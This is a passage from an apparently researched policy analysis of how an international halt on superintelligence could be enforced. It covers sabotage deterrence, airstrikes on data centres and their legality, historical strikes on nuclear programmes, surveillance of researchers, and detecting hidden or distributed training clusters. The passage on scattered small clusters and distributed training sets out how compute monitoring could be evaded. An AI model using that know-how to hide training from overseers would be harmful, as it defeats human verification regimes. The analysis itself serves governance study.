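MAIM also requires governments to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would. They argue that training AI is a normal and legitimate activity today, while attacking a data centre is considered unacceptable, and that Washington might easily take a Chinese threat for a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to new dangers, and that nuclear deterrence, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies need little justification to prepare attacks on a rival's computers, since that is already their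 job.

A government that could sabotage a rival might not want to. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then copy them and put them to better use. Sabotage would interfere with that plan. In another chapter, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country safely invade or dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because there are too many ways to protect a nuclear force. A leader who agreed would have much less reason to risk a conflict over AI. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, which may be wrong.

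These doubts matter less for a halt. Members that joined because they feared losing control of ASI would still have that fear even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. But sabotage that only delays a project helps them less than it helps the rivals in MAIM. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. In a race that close, six months of sabotage could let the follower overtake the leader. Under a halt, nobody else is racing, so the holdout would still reach ASI first, after a delay.

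Sabotage would therefore have to continue for as long as the halt did. If each attack delayed a determined project by six months, a ten-year delay would take 20 successful attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that saboteurs might run out of methods, because each attack uses one up and the target strengthens its defences.

If delay isn't enough to deter a government, the coalition could threaten to hurt it in other ways, such as attacking targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers this much more likely to get out of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence and think carefully designed measures might help discourage a race. But they too see a danger that if sabotage becomes harder, threats of missile strikes may be the only deterrent left.

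Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If a state ignored the threat, its rivals could start with minor sabotage and show that they were willing to go further. The state would have to spend money on defences, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking anyone. This makes sense for states that expect to live with each other's advanced AI, but a coalition that thinks any ASI would kill everyone can't accept one built by safer methods.

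### From mutual sabotage to a halt

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe a scenario much like MAIM, which they call "Threat of Sabotage." Even without a treaty, countries keep their AI weak because they expect rivals to interfere with anything stronger. Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely or stable this would be. It would work only if governments could detect and disrupt a project before its owner could complete a breakout.

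Deterrence by sabotage would also require AI companies to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but not so secure that foreign governments could no longer spy on them or sabotage them. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security anyway, so they could well end this deterrence by accident.

Barnett and Scher suggest ways to make the situation more stable. States could let each other monitor AI sites, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed countries to fly over each other's territory. They could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could also slow a breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

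With enough of these measures, the rivals would have most of what Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere. They could then use it to begin a halt, with monitoring already in place and governments used to the idea that some projects are off limits.

The last step requires states to fear the technology itself as well as each other. Two states that trusted each other not to seek dominance would no longer have a reason for sabotage, but either might still rush to build ASI for profit and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher don't recommend waiting for events to take this route. They rate the risk of war as high in a Threat of Sabotage world and low under a halt, although the low rating assumes that most countries accept the halt.

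Like a holdout under sanctions, one that joined a halt mainly to escape constant sabotage would need assurance that the pressure would end once inspectors were in place.

### Blaming the wrong country

Keeping sabotage secret makes it easier for the target's leaders not to respond. But when sabotage is secret, a country may blame the wrong country for an attack or mistake an accident for one.

Fearon points out that when something breaks, a state may be unable to tell whether an enemy sabotaged it or its own people made a mistake. Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. A government that expected sabotage might find it hard to believe that so many failures were accidental.

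A real attack could also mislead the victim about who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. A third state with a weak AI programme could damage a Chinese project and let China blame the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can deter without attribution, but the victim still has to decide whom to punish.

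The MIRI agreement reduces this danger by requiring members to declare their Protective Actions, which means giving up the advantage of secrecy. That is probably worthwhile for a coalition trying to enforce a known rule, because a holdout that doesn't know why its computers are failing has no reason to change its behavior.

Preparations for sabotage can look like the start of a war. Saboteurs need access to a target's systems well in advance, and access to a data centre's power supply might also let them black out a city. In 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict. China could draw the same conclusion if it found American code in its power grid, even if the code was there only to stop a training run.

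Sabotage that only corrupts data is fairly reversible, because the owner can restore a copy. But it is also the kind least likely to delay a project for long. Destroyed chips can't be restored, and a holdout under an export ban might never replace them.

How the target could retaliate depends partly on who attacked it. Under MAIM, both sides have frontier projects to lose. Members of a halt would have given theirs up, so a holdout that wanted revenge would be more likely to attack banks or power stations, much as Iran allegedly did after Stuxnet. A nuclear-armed holdout could also threaten nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

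The shortage of time may be the greatest danger. A government can lose its hidden access to a rival's computers whenever the rival discovers it, so it has a reason to use that access before it is certain of the threat. Arnold describes a spiral that could follow, in which each side fears that the other will attack first if it seems close to ASI, and so considers attacking first itself. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think escalating in small steps would slow things down, since a minor attack warns the target and gives it a chance to back off. That requires the target to recognise the first attack as minor while it is still working out what has happened.

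Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He can accept that promise because he expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, without a moment when one country suddenly dominates. Members of a halt could make the same promise to each other, but if they made it to a holdout, they would give up sabotage, their quickest response short of open attack.

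## What would military strikes on data centres risk?

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should fear a war with it less than a breach of the ban.

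Past strikes on nuclear programmes suggest that bombing could destroy a known data centre in a weak country and delay its project, though it might persuade the government to try harder in secret. Most such strikes would be illegal under current law. Against a country with nuclear weapons, a strike would make sense only to leaders who thought the danger from ASI was very high, and that country might not believe their threat to strike.

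### What Yudkowsky proposed

Some readers misread Yudkowsky's article as a call for nuclear war, partly because it said that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the war his own plan might cause.

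Within two days Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk was that the target might retaliate. He supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. But he confirmed that the coalition should strike even if the holdout had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

He also wanted the coalition to announce this well in advance. Otherwise, if Russia was building a forbidden cluster and wrongly believed that a nuclear threat would make the coalition back down, both sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) makes the same argument about North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs. It cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness. Yudkowsky wants the use of force to be as predictable as a good law, so that everyone can avoid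 it.

A reader discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that attacking countries that never signed a treaty isn't treaty enforcement. Yudkowsky accepts that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and calls his proposal extraordinary. He cites one precedent, Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Another objection is that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other ways to stop a holdout, such as cutting off its chips, money and internet access. That is a good reason to try those measures first, but they would be less effective against a holdout that already has the chips and is months from finishing its AI system.

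### The limits in Article XII

Scher and colleagues turned this idea into rules in their agreement. MIRI presents the agreement partly as a way to avoid war, because governments that understood the danger might otherwise attack each other's AI projects.

Article XII requires force to be a proportionate last resort and forbids members to use it as a pretext for seizing territory or resources or overthrowing a government. It also bars permanent occupation but seems to allow temporary occupation, which could matter if soldiers had to remove thousands of chips.

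An attacker that has published its targets and conditions must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, if the holdout gives up or destroys its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The council reviews the attack afterwards, subject to its members' vetoes.

The protection for civilians is weaker. Members must limit harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which a government could interpret very loosely. The article also doesn't specify whether members may target researchers, as Israel did in June 2025 when it killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. A final treaty should probably forbid killing researchers, if only because Scher and colleagues hope that those in secret projects will come forward as whistleblowers.

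The members' promise not to retaliate doesn't bind a holdout or its allies outside the agreement. The holdout would see foreign aircraft bombing its territory to enforce a treaty it never joined. The limits on a strike might still help a little, because a government has less reason to fight for its survival if it believes, even while under attack, that the bombing will stop at one data centre.

Before an attack can properly end, someone also has to check that the danger has gone, and bombing can make that harder. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British bombing in December 1998 after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing, and UN inspections didn't resume for almost four years.

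### Would a strike be legal?

Article XII bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter bans states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Many accept pre-emptive force, which is used against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. British forces destroyed it on the American side of the border in 1837. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for self-defence had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving no time to deliberate. Preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later, and most lawyers consider it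 illegal without the Security Council's approval.

Article XII calls its strikes "pre-emptive", but most of them would be preventive. It lets members attack someone who "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, even if that party is not about to attack anyone. A strike on a data centre that might produce ASI in two years would fail Webster's test.

The best counterargument is that imminence should depend partly on whether there will be another chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed this as one relevant factor in 2012. If nobody can stop ASI once it exists, the last chance comes before anyone builds it. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups planning attacks, and the same argument could excuse bombing almost any weapons programme that a neighbour feared.

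It is also unclear whether building ASI would count as an attack, because a company that lost control of its AI would have caused an accident, however terrible. International law has a defence of necessity for states facing grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker outside British waters, to burn its oil before more reached the coast. But under the International Law Commission's rules, necessity can't excuse aggression against another state, so it would be a weak defence for bombing a foreign data centre.

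The UN Security Council has already judged a similar case. Israel said it had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence, because Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days after the attack, the council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to compensation. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to strike, but pointed out that the condemnation makes Osirak a poor precedent for lawful force. The council imposed no sanctions, however, so the case does more to suggest that a country could carry out such a strike without being punished.

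A new treaty couldn't remove this problem. Its members could perhaps consent to strikes on their own territory but not on another country's, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

The coalition could ask the Security Council to authorise a strike. A UN panel recommended in 2004 that any government with a good case for preventive force do this. If the United States and China had both joined the halt, they would need to keep only Britain, France and Russia from using their vetoes. That seems achievable if the holdout is weak and has no powerful allies, but Russia would veto a strike on itself.

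The legality of a strike would affect whether other countries shared intelligence, opened their airspace or stayed in the coalition, even though a legal argument won't stop a government that thinks its whole population is about to die. A looser rule would also be open to abuse, because any government that wanted to bomb a rival could say that one of the rival's data centres was working on ASI, and few outsiders would be able to check.

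### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Yudkowsky argues that without the Osirak strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to test claims like this. She found that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to the bomb, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where there had been none. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

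The strike may therefore have led Iraq to replace a visible project, which had French technicians and international inspectors on site, with a hidden one that had much more support from Iraq's leaders. It is hard to say whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner without the strike, because nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 had a better result. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no good public evidence that it tried again before civil war broke out in 2011. Secrecy probably helped. Israel didn't officially admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so its president could avoid a war without looking weak. Article XII would rule out that kind of silence, because it requires a public statement as soon as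 security permits. This makes abuse harder, but it could also make a holdout's leaders feel they have to respond.

Iran was a much harder target. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade.

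In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, starting a much longer war. That war had causes besides the nuclear programme, but the first round of bombing clearly hadn't settled the dispute over the programme, and it had left the attackers knowing less about what remained of it.

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at many more cases in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), which covers attacks on nuclear programmes from the Second World War to 2007. They found that strikes delayed some programmes and made little difference to others. In an earlier study, they found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic or an enemy they had already fought. A coalition might likewise be quicker to bomb an enemy's data centre than an equally dangerous one in a friendly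 country.

A strike on an AI project might do more lasting damage than a strike on a nuclear programme, because few holdouts could replace their chips. But like sabotage, it would have to happen before the holdout finished a model, since a finished model can be copied.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, nobody knew how a commercial data centre would fare in an air attack. On 2 March that year, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reports that Iran was attacking Gulf states in retaliation for the strikes that killed Khamenei.

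*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes what are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war. An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, but it isn't known whether the attacks affected them. Customers across the region lost access to banking, payment and delivery services.

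In September Amazon said it still could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently. Drones may not be the only reason the damage lasted. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), and a company has little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone.

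Still, an undefended data centre seems fairly easy to put out of action for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that destroying some of the cooling units can take one fully offline. An attacker that did only this might kill fewer people and leave most of the chips intact. But the owner could replace the cooling units, so a coalition that wanted a lasting result would have to destroy or seize the chips.

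Data centres are unlikely to stay this exposed. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that those in the Middle East might need missile defences. By September the UAE was considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A government that planned to defy a halt would have even more reason to protect its own.

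The attacks also show how a holdout might retaliate. Iran couldn't easily hit data centres in the United States, so it hit American-owned ones in neighbouring countries. A holdout would know where many of the coalition's declared data centres were, and might attack them even in countries that had no part in the strike against it.

The outages also suggest that strikes could cause considerable "collateral harm". Unless the holdout kept its ASI project in a separate building, bombing the project could also shut down banks and hospitals.

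### A rough calculation

Suppose a holdout's AI project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and an airstrike would cut that chance to 8%. With eight billion people alive, the strike would save 160 million lives on average. Suppose the strike also has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a quarter of humanity, or two billion people. That is an average loss of 100 million lives, so under these assumptions the strike would save more lives than it would take.

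If the chance of extinction is 1%, the strike saves 0.2% of humanity, or 16 million people, but still leads to 100 million deaths. The number of lives saved equals the number lost when the chance of extinction is 6.25%.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had much the same argument. One, who put the risk at about 1%, thought that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were that low, but would support them if it were 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million. That is true, but a strike that removed a fifth of the risk would save only 16 million of them on average.

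All these numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the answer. The table gives average losses as a percentage of humanity.

| Change | Loss prevented | Loss risked | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.25 | Striking |
| Chance of extinction is 1% | 0.2 | 1.25 | Holding back |
| Strike removes half the danger | 5 | 1.25 | Striking |
| Only one alarm in three is real | 0.67 | 1.25 | Holding back |
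| It takes five strikes, each with a 5% risk of war | 2 | 5.7 | Holding back |
| Risk of war is 20% | 2 | 5 | Holding back |

The row on false alarms may be the most important. If intelligence agencies often mistake harmless projects for dangerous ones, the coalition risks war with every strike, but only some strikes do any good.

The calculation also leaves out factors that could matter more than any of these numbers. It counts only people alive now. Humanity could recover from a war that killed a quarter of people, but not from extinction, so anyone who cares a great deal about future generations will see a much stronger case for striking. But a strike could also increase the danger, as one may have done in Iraq. If a strike convinced a government to put more money into a secret project and raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 11%, it would be a mistake even with no risk of war.

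The calculation compares a strike only with doing nothing, although the coalition could also negotiate, sabotage the project or wait for better evidence. It leaves out the effect of a war on AI development, which a war might slow by wrecking the chip industry or speed up by prompting every surviving country to start a crash programme. It also assumes that killing people with bombs is no worse than failing to save the same number, which many people would reject.

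Nobody can reliably tell a 5% risk of war from a 1% risk, and that difference alone can decide whether the calculation favours a strike. The calculation is more useful for showing what a government would have to believe to justify a strike than for deciding whether to launch one.

### Weak and nuclear-armed holdouts

The risk of war is much lower against a weak holdout, but so is the danger from its project. Suppose a poor country with a few thousand smuggled chips has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and bombing it has a 0.1% chance of starting the same terrible war. A strike that removed a fifth of the danger would prevent an average loss of 0.02% but add an average loss of 0.025% from war, so the two would be close to equal. The coalition would usually have better choices anyway, such as a blockade or taking more time.

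A coalition that threatens a nuclear-armed holdout needs the threat to be believed, because carrying it out could be a disaster. If China gave the United States six months to close its leading AI companies or have their data centres bombed, Washington would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably also speed up its AI work and move it somewhere safer. A nuclear-armed holdout could react to a coalition's threat in the same way.

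A country that refuses to join would have some reason to doubt a threat to bomb its data centres. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb, the United States considered bombing the country's Yongbyon nuclear complex. The Pentagon expected a war that could kill huge numbers of people in Seoul, and the United States made a deal with North Korea instead. A law North Korea passed in 2022 allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating attack on important strategic targets, which could well include a data centre.

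Yudkowsky doesn't think North Korea would use nuclear weapons over a data centre, since that would end badly for North Korea. Recent events give his view some support. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, and in June Ukraine destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers, and neither Pakistan nor Russia replied with nuclear weapons. But these attacks didn't threaten anything that Pakistani or Russian leaders considered decisive for the future. A government that believed ASI would make it safe forever might accept more risk to keep its project.

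Such examples can also make leaders overconfident. Katzke and Futerman warn that having a non-nuclear option might make an attack on an American ASI project more likely, because the attacker would expect to keep the war limited. The same reasoning would apply to a coalition attacking a holdout.

The coalition's leaders would also have to be very afraid of ASI. If a strike had a 20% chance of starting the war in the earlier example, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. If it again cut that chance by a fifth, leaders would have to put the chance of extinction above 25%. Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher, but few people in government have said anything similar.

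If the United States and China had already shut down their own frontier projects at enormous cost, a holdout would find it much harder to believe that they were bluffing about the danger. A threat to strike would also be more believable if it concerned one specific act, such as starting a training run above the limit, and if the holdout could end the crisis by letting inspectors in.

The risk would also depend on which country was making the threat. North Korea relies on China for most of its trade and much of its fuel. If China had joined the halt, it could put heavy pressure on North Korea without any bombing, and North Korea could not count on Chinese help in a war. Russia has no such protector. Yudkowsky's approach is most dangerous with a country like Russia, because both sides might make firm public commitments, each hoping the other would back down.

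### A coalition to defeat ASI

Some governments may want ASI too much for any threat to work. In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a halt should therefore aim to make building ASI impossible rather than deter it. He compares such a halt to a military coalition against a common enemy. The Western Allies and the Soviet Union put aside their hostility to fight Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. He thinks the United States and China could also work together despite their rivalry if they came to see ASI as that kind of threat.

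The comparison helps explain why countries might accept the cost of a halt. The Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP at its peak, and Abecassis expects a halt to cost far less. The comparison also explains why members might use force against an outsider, which would seem strange in an ordinary arms control treaty.

But Abecassis acknowledges the possible objection that ASI is not a clear or external threat, or one that a coalition can defeat. Germany and Japan had already invaded other countries when most of their enemies joined forces. A coalition against ASI would have to go to war based on a forecast, and its members might disagree about it just when they had to decide whether to strike.

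Wartime coalitions also tend to be short-lived. One of Abecassis's examples, the Holy League of 1571, defeated the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto, but Venice made a separate peace less than two years later. He says coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and a halt might have to last for decades. If the halt worked, people would see no ASI and no disaster in that time, and it would become steadily harder to persuade them that a data centre on the other side of the world was worth a war.

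## How do the plans deal with companies, researchers and members that quit?

Sanctions and air strikes put pressure on governments, but they are much less useful against a researcher who takes a job abroad or a group that hides a few chips in an ordinary building. A member that quits is a different problem, because it keeps its chips and trained staff.

The MIRI agreement has rules for companies, researchers and members that quit. Its rules for companies and researchers would probably stop most of them, but would also significantly restrict civil liberties. The rules for members that quit look weaker because they depend on those members' cooperation.

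### Forbidden work abroad

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues limits research on better training methods, better chips and ways to train a model across many sites. The technical body decides whether governments must monitor or ban each kind of research.

The article bars members from helping anyone do banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing. Scher and colleagues made the list broad to catch projects split between countries, such as a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. A company that moved to a holdout country could take its code and some of its staff, but investors and suppliers in member states would have to stop dealing with it.

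Researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could still face arrest, and MIRI wants them to know this. MIRI would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries.

Article VIII binds governments, so this threat depends on each member having its own law to punish its citizens for research done abroad. Police could then arrest a researcher who came home or passed through a member state, but not one who stayed in the holdout. The threat could also deter researchers who regret leaving from coming home, since they might go to prison. The agreement protects people who report violations, but it doesn't clearly protect them from punishment for their own part in those violations, as an amnesty would.

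MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a holdout would have to pay more to hire them. The International Science and Technology Center has done something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. AI researchers are far more expensive, but paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, much less than AI companies spend on data centres. The payments wouldn't win over people who badly want to build ASI.

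### Can anyone watch the people who matter?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the contributor lists for six models, which total 2,708 names, and rounded up generously because companies such as Anthropic publish no comparable list. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. In 2025 David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget for compute. The wider pool is much larger: about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge.

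Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If two officials can interview one researcher a day, 200 days a year, interviewing 5,000 researchers four times a year would take 200 officials, and interviewing 70,000 that often would take 2,800. A coalition of great powers could supply either number of officials, but it couldn't interview millions of people.

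It would also be hard to recruit the best people in secret. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that others might notice if top researchers disappeared into a hidden programme. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. Under a research ban, though, everyone would stop publishing, so no one could infer a secret programme from a lack of papers.

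Small projects are harder to catch, and Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check on a research ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready to use and others may be undesirable. Barnett adds that watching people would achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves, as they already do in part.

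Whistleblowers may be the best source on a hidden project, because the people working on it may be afraid of it too. Article X forbids retaliation against them and their families, cancels contracts that would silence them, and has members offer them asylum.

AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, describes exit agreements that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. Staff who refused to sign risked losing shares that could be worth millions. Even so, AIWI found sixteen cases of insiders raising safety concerns anonymously through journalists in about a year to February 2026.

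Whistleblower protection is also fairly easy to agree on. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that even libertarian-minded commentators have welcomed bills to protect AI whistleblowers. But it would help least in repressive countries, where the coalition would most need whistleblowers. An engineer on a secret project in North Korea, for example, has no free press to talk to and would have to escape before an offer of asylum could help.

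### The cost to civil liberties

These rules would restrict many people who have done nothing dangerous. Teaching or publishing a prohibited idea could be a crime, and a researcher in California might have to answer questions from Chinese officials. An official from the researcher's own country could attend the interview. The official's presence might protect an American from intimidation, but it might also stop a Chinese researcher from speaking freely.

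The head of the technical body can also change the boundaries as quickly as the limits on training, so lawful work could become illegal overnight. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and that members might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

The United States has restricted ideas before. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

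Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, but they consider the alternative worse. If a company built a controllable ASI, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They suggest limiting governments' new powers with narrow definitions, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that a research ban would prevent a worse intrusion. If training methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous and governments might monitor them, which they think would be wrong.

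That is a good reply for anyone who expects ASI soon. For a reader who doesn't, the agreement means a sure loss of some freedom to guard against an unlikely danger. The reply also barely covers how an authoritarian member might use the rules. China, for example, could accuse an exiled dissident with technical skills of doing banned research and ask other members to arrest them. A later draft could require judges from several countries to review the evidence before any arrest.

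### Small and scattered clusters

Some holdouts would stay in the country and hide their chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because clusters that size need large buildings and a lot of power. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and sting operations.

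Their schedule for finding clusters roughly matches how quickly each size could reach the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ceiling | Target for finding them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Perhaps quite difficult |
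| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The schedule treats each cluster separately, but clusters could work together. In ordinary training, chips in one building exchange results constantly over very fast cables. Newer methods need much less communication, so distant sites can share a training run over the internet. Twelve sites with 16 H100s each, about $6 million of chips in total, could reach the ceiling in two months if they shared the work perfectly.

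In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that such methods make training harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites their report that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, but according to the same paper, governments could lose the ability to spot frontier training within a decade if the methods keep improving. The paper also cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general.

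MIRI's proposed agreement already forbids training a model across scattered sites, but MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that someone could collect thousands of chips in small sites and deny everything if inspectors found one. It therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, for each unmonitored site. It estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks at least one technician would probably reveal the operation.

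These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so they could be quite wrong. According to MIRI's summary of the research, a scattered network could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. A government or one of the largest companies could afford that, but almost no other private group could. A government outside the agreement wouldn't need to hide from its own police, and might scatter its chips mainly so that no single building would be worth bombing.

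A small group would find it much easier to start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models made before the halt to 10²³ FLOP, because developers have already published many of them and nobody can recall the copies. But 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks. The two years of protection therefore apply only to models trained from scratch.

Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A company that had trained a dangerous model before the halt might need only a hidden cluster to use it.

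### When a government shelters a company

Suppose a start-up takes 3,000 H100s to a country outside the agreement and begins a forbidden training run. Article XII allows force against any "State or other actor", so members could bomb the data centre without accusing the host government of anything. That government would probably still treat the bombing as an attack on the country.

A dispute over a private project is easier for both sides to settle. The host government can close the company without abandoning any plan of its own, and members can offer the government computing power in return. There would usually be time to negotiate. Unless training methods improved, 3,000 H100s running at full speed would take more than ten years to complete a training run a thousand times larger than the ceiling.

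Members could meanwhile freeze the company's accounts, charge its executives, and offer its engineers jobs and asylum. These measures are fairly reversible. They suit a company better than a state because employees can resign and investors can pull out.

The worst mistake might be to threaten the host government too early. A government that had hardly noticed the start-up could conclude from the threats that the company was extremely valuable and take it over, and the coalition would then face a state project. A state could also pass off its own project as private from the start, so members would need to know who was funding the project.

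The closest precedent for a host country refusing to act is discouraging. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Taliban would not hand over Osama bin Laden, and the United States invaded Afghanistan and stayed for twenty years. The invasion had wide support at first because al-Qaeda had just killed nearly 3,000 people. A coalition would find it much harder to justify a war over an AI company that had attacked nobody. If the host had nuclear weapons, they would in effect protect the company too.

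### When a member quits

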